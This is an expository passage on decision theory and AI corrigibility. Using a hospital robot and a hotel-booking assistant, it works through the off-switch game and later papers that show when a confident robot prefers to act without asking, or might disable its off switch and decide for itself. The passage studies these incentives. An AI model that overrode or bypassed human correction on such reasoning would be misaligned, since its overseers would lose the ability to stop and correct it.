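The hospital robot could have the same problem after a delivery. Suppose there is a 1% chance something went wrong, and each check finds and corrects 90% of remaining failures. As before, success is worth 100 and failure −200.

| Check | Risk of failure afterwards | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 2.7 |
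| Second | 0.01% | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.001% | 0.027 |
| Fourth | 0.0001% | 0.0027 |

A robot that only maximises its probability of success will never stop checking, because each check raises that probability a little. But if each check also lowers utility by a fixed amount, however small, that loss eventually exceeds the gain from another check. If the loss is 0.01 per check, the robot should stop after three checks. Even if success and failure mattered ten million times as much, it should stop after ten.

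Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires both that risk never quite disappears (the non-zero reading) and that further effort keeps reducing it. If only a common-cause error remains, the robot has to find a different kind of check.

Even a robot that cares only about success will stop checking when another check would add more risk than it removes. Suppose each check has a 0.005% chance of ruining the delivery, perhaps because the robot spills the tablets while counting them. The third check lowers the risk from other causes by 0.009 percentage points, so it is still worthwhile. The fourth lowers it by only 0.0009 points, so the robot would stop after three unless it found a safer way to check.

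A penalty on effort protects other people only if it includes what they lose. A robot penalized only for the electricity it uses may leave a nurse to answer the same question all night. The designer has to decide what to include, which is part of the difficulty of specifying a goal.

A sufficiency threshold, as in satisficing, also lets the robot stop. If being 99.9% sure of success is good enough, one check will do. But if a 0.5% chance of an error in the admissions record remains whatever the robot does, it will never reach 99.9% and may keep looking for new checks forever. A threshold also does not rule out extreme plans. Installing a camera above every bed might make the robot 99.99% sure of success, which also meets the threshold.

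### The off-switch game

In Bostrom's example, the machine knows what its goal is but doubts whether it has reached it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is also uncertain about the goal itself. The robot wants whatever is best for a particular person but does not know exactly what she wants.

The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing its supervisor's control. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it would like to do and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. If she allows the action whenever its value to her is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because it keeps every good result and replaces every bad one with 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

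Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an artificial assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and in that case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth

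0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still slightly better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from waiting when the robot's credences about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The gain, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

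*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

*C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *S* measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. If she always decides correctly and the robot's estimate of that value has a mean *μ* of 40, waiting gains about 0.17 when the standard deviation *σ* is 20 and about 3.3, nearly twenty times as much, when *σ* is 40. If she presses the switch at random, *S* is 0, so the robot cannot gain by waiting and has no reason to let her switch it off.

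Doubt about facts can also give this robot a reason to wait. Even if it knows exactly what the person wants, the person may know something about the world that it doesn't. For example, a nurse may know that the patient in the left-hand room went home an hour ago. So Loosemore's five facts can make a machine hold back if its goal is to serve the people who object and it thinks their objections are informed.

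### When the person may be wrong

The robot's willingness to wait depends on how much it trusts the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game to two probabilities, that the person prefers the action and that she decides rationally. Suppose the hospital robot finds the patient asleep and must decide whether to wake her for her medicine. Waking her is worth 100 if the nurse really wants this and −200 if she doesn't, and letting her sleep is worth 0. The robot can act at once, or ask the nurse and do as she says. The nurse sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because she has misread the chart, and she is equally likely to do so whichever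 answer is right.

| Credence that the nurse wants the patient woken | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if she is never wrong | Asking is better if she is wrong less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 70 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 90 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 97 | 99 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 90% confident should ask a nurse who is wrong 5% of the time, but a robot that is 99% confident should not. If the time lost by asking also counted as a loss of 0.5, a robot that is 99.9% confident would not ask even a nurse who is never wrong.

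*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but that if her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. This uncertainty may not be enough. At 0.99 in the table, the robot is still uncertain but prefers not to ask a nurse who makes a few mistakes.

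Neth makes the same objection using the hotel example. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, it is better for him to book without asking when the chance that Alice's answer is misleading exceeds about 1.2%. She might lie, deceive herself, or say "yes" over a line so bad that it sounds like "no". If there is any chance of a misleading answer, Rob will not defer once he is confident enough about the booking.

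Neth accepts that a robot with good evidence can rationally overrule a mistaken person, but points out that this depends on the robot's starting credences being reasonable. Suppose the designers give the hospital robot a credence of 0.999 that a nurse wants the patient woken, although nurses actually want such patients woken only 70% of the time. If nurses give wrong answers 1% of the time, the robot will wake every patient without asking, for an average value of 10, when asking would have averaged about 69. The game was meant to help designers who cannot write down exactly what people want, but writing down the right credences about that may be just as hard.

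Other versions of the game also have to assume something about these credences. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature picks the action's value from a probability distribution, and only the person learns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* assumes that both players know the starting probabilities, but notes that this is unlikely in practice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot learns what the person wants by observing her preferences between actions. Learning from good evidence makes a robot more useful, but as its credence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, it also becomes less willing to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

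Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one with too little confidence cannot tell which action to propose. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

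Doubts about its own reasoning can make a robot less willing to ask. The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent is certain that it will update its credences correctly. Neth argues that a sophisticated machine should not be certain of this, because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation and any physical system may malfunction. Suppose the hospital robot has to interpret the nurse's answer itself, and a fault sometimes makes it do the opposite of what she says. In the calculation, this has the same effect as a mistake by the nurse. The robot should refuse to ask if it expects the fault more than 18% of the time when its credence is 0.9, or more than 0.2% of the time when its credence is 0.999. A switch that lets the nurse cut the power directly would avoid this fault, but the robot would still have to leave the switch working.
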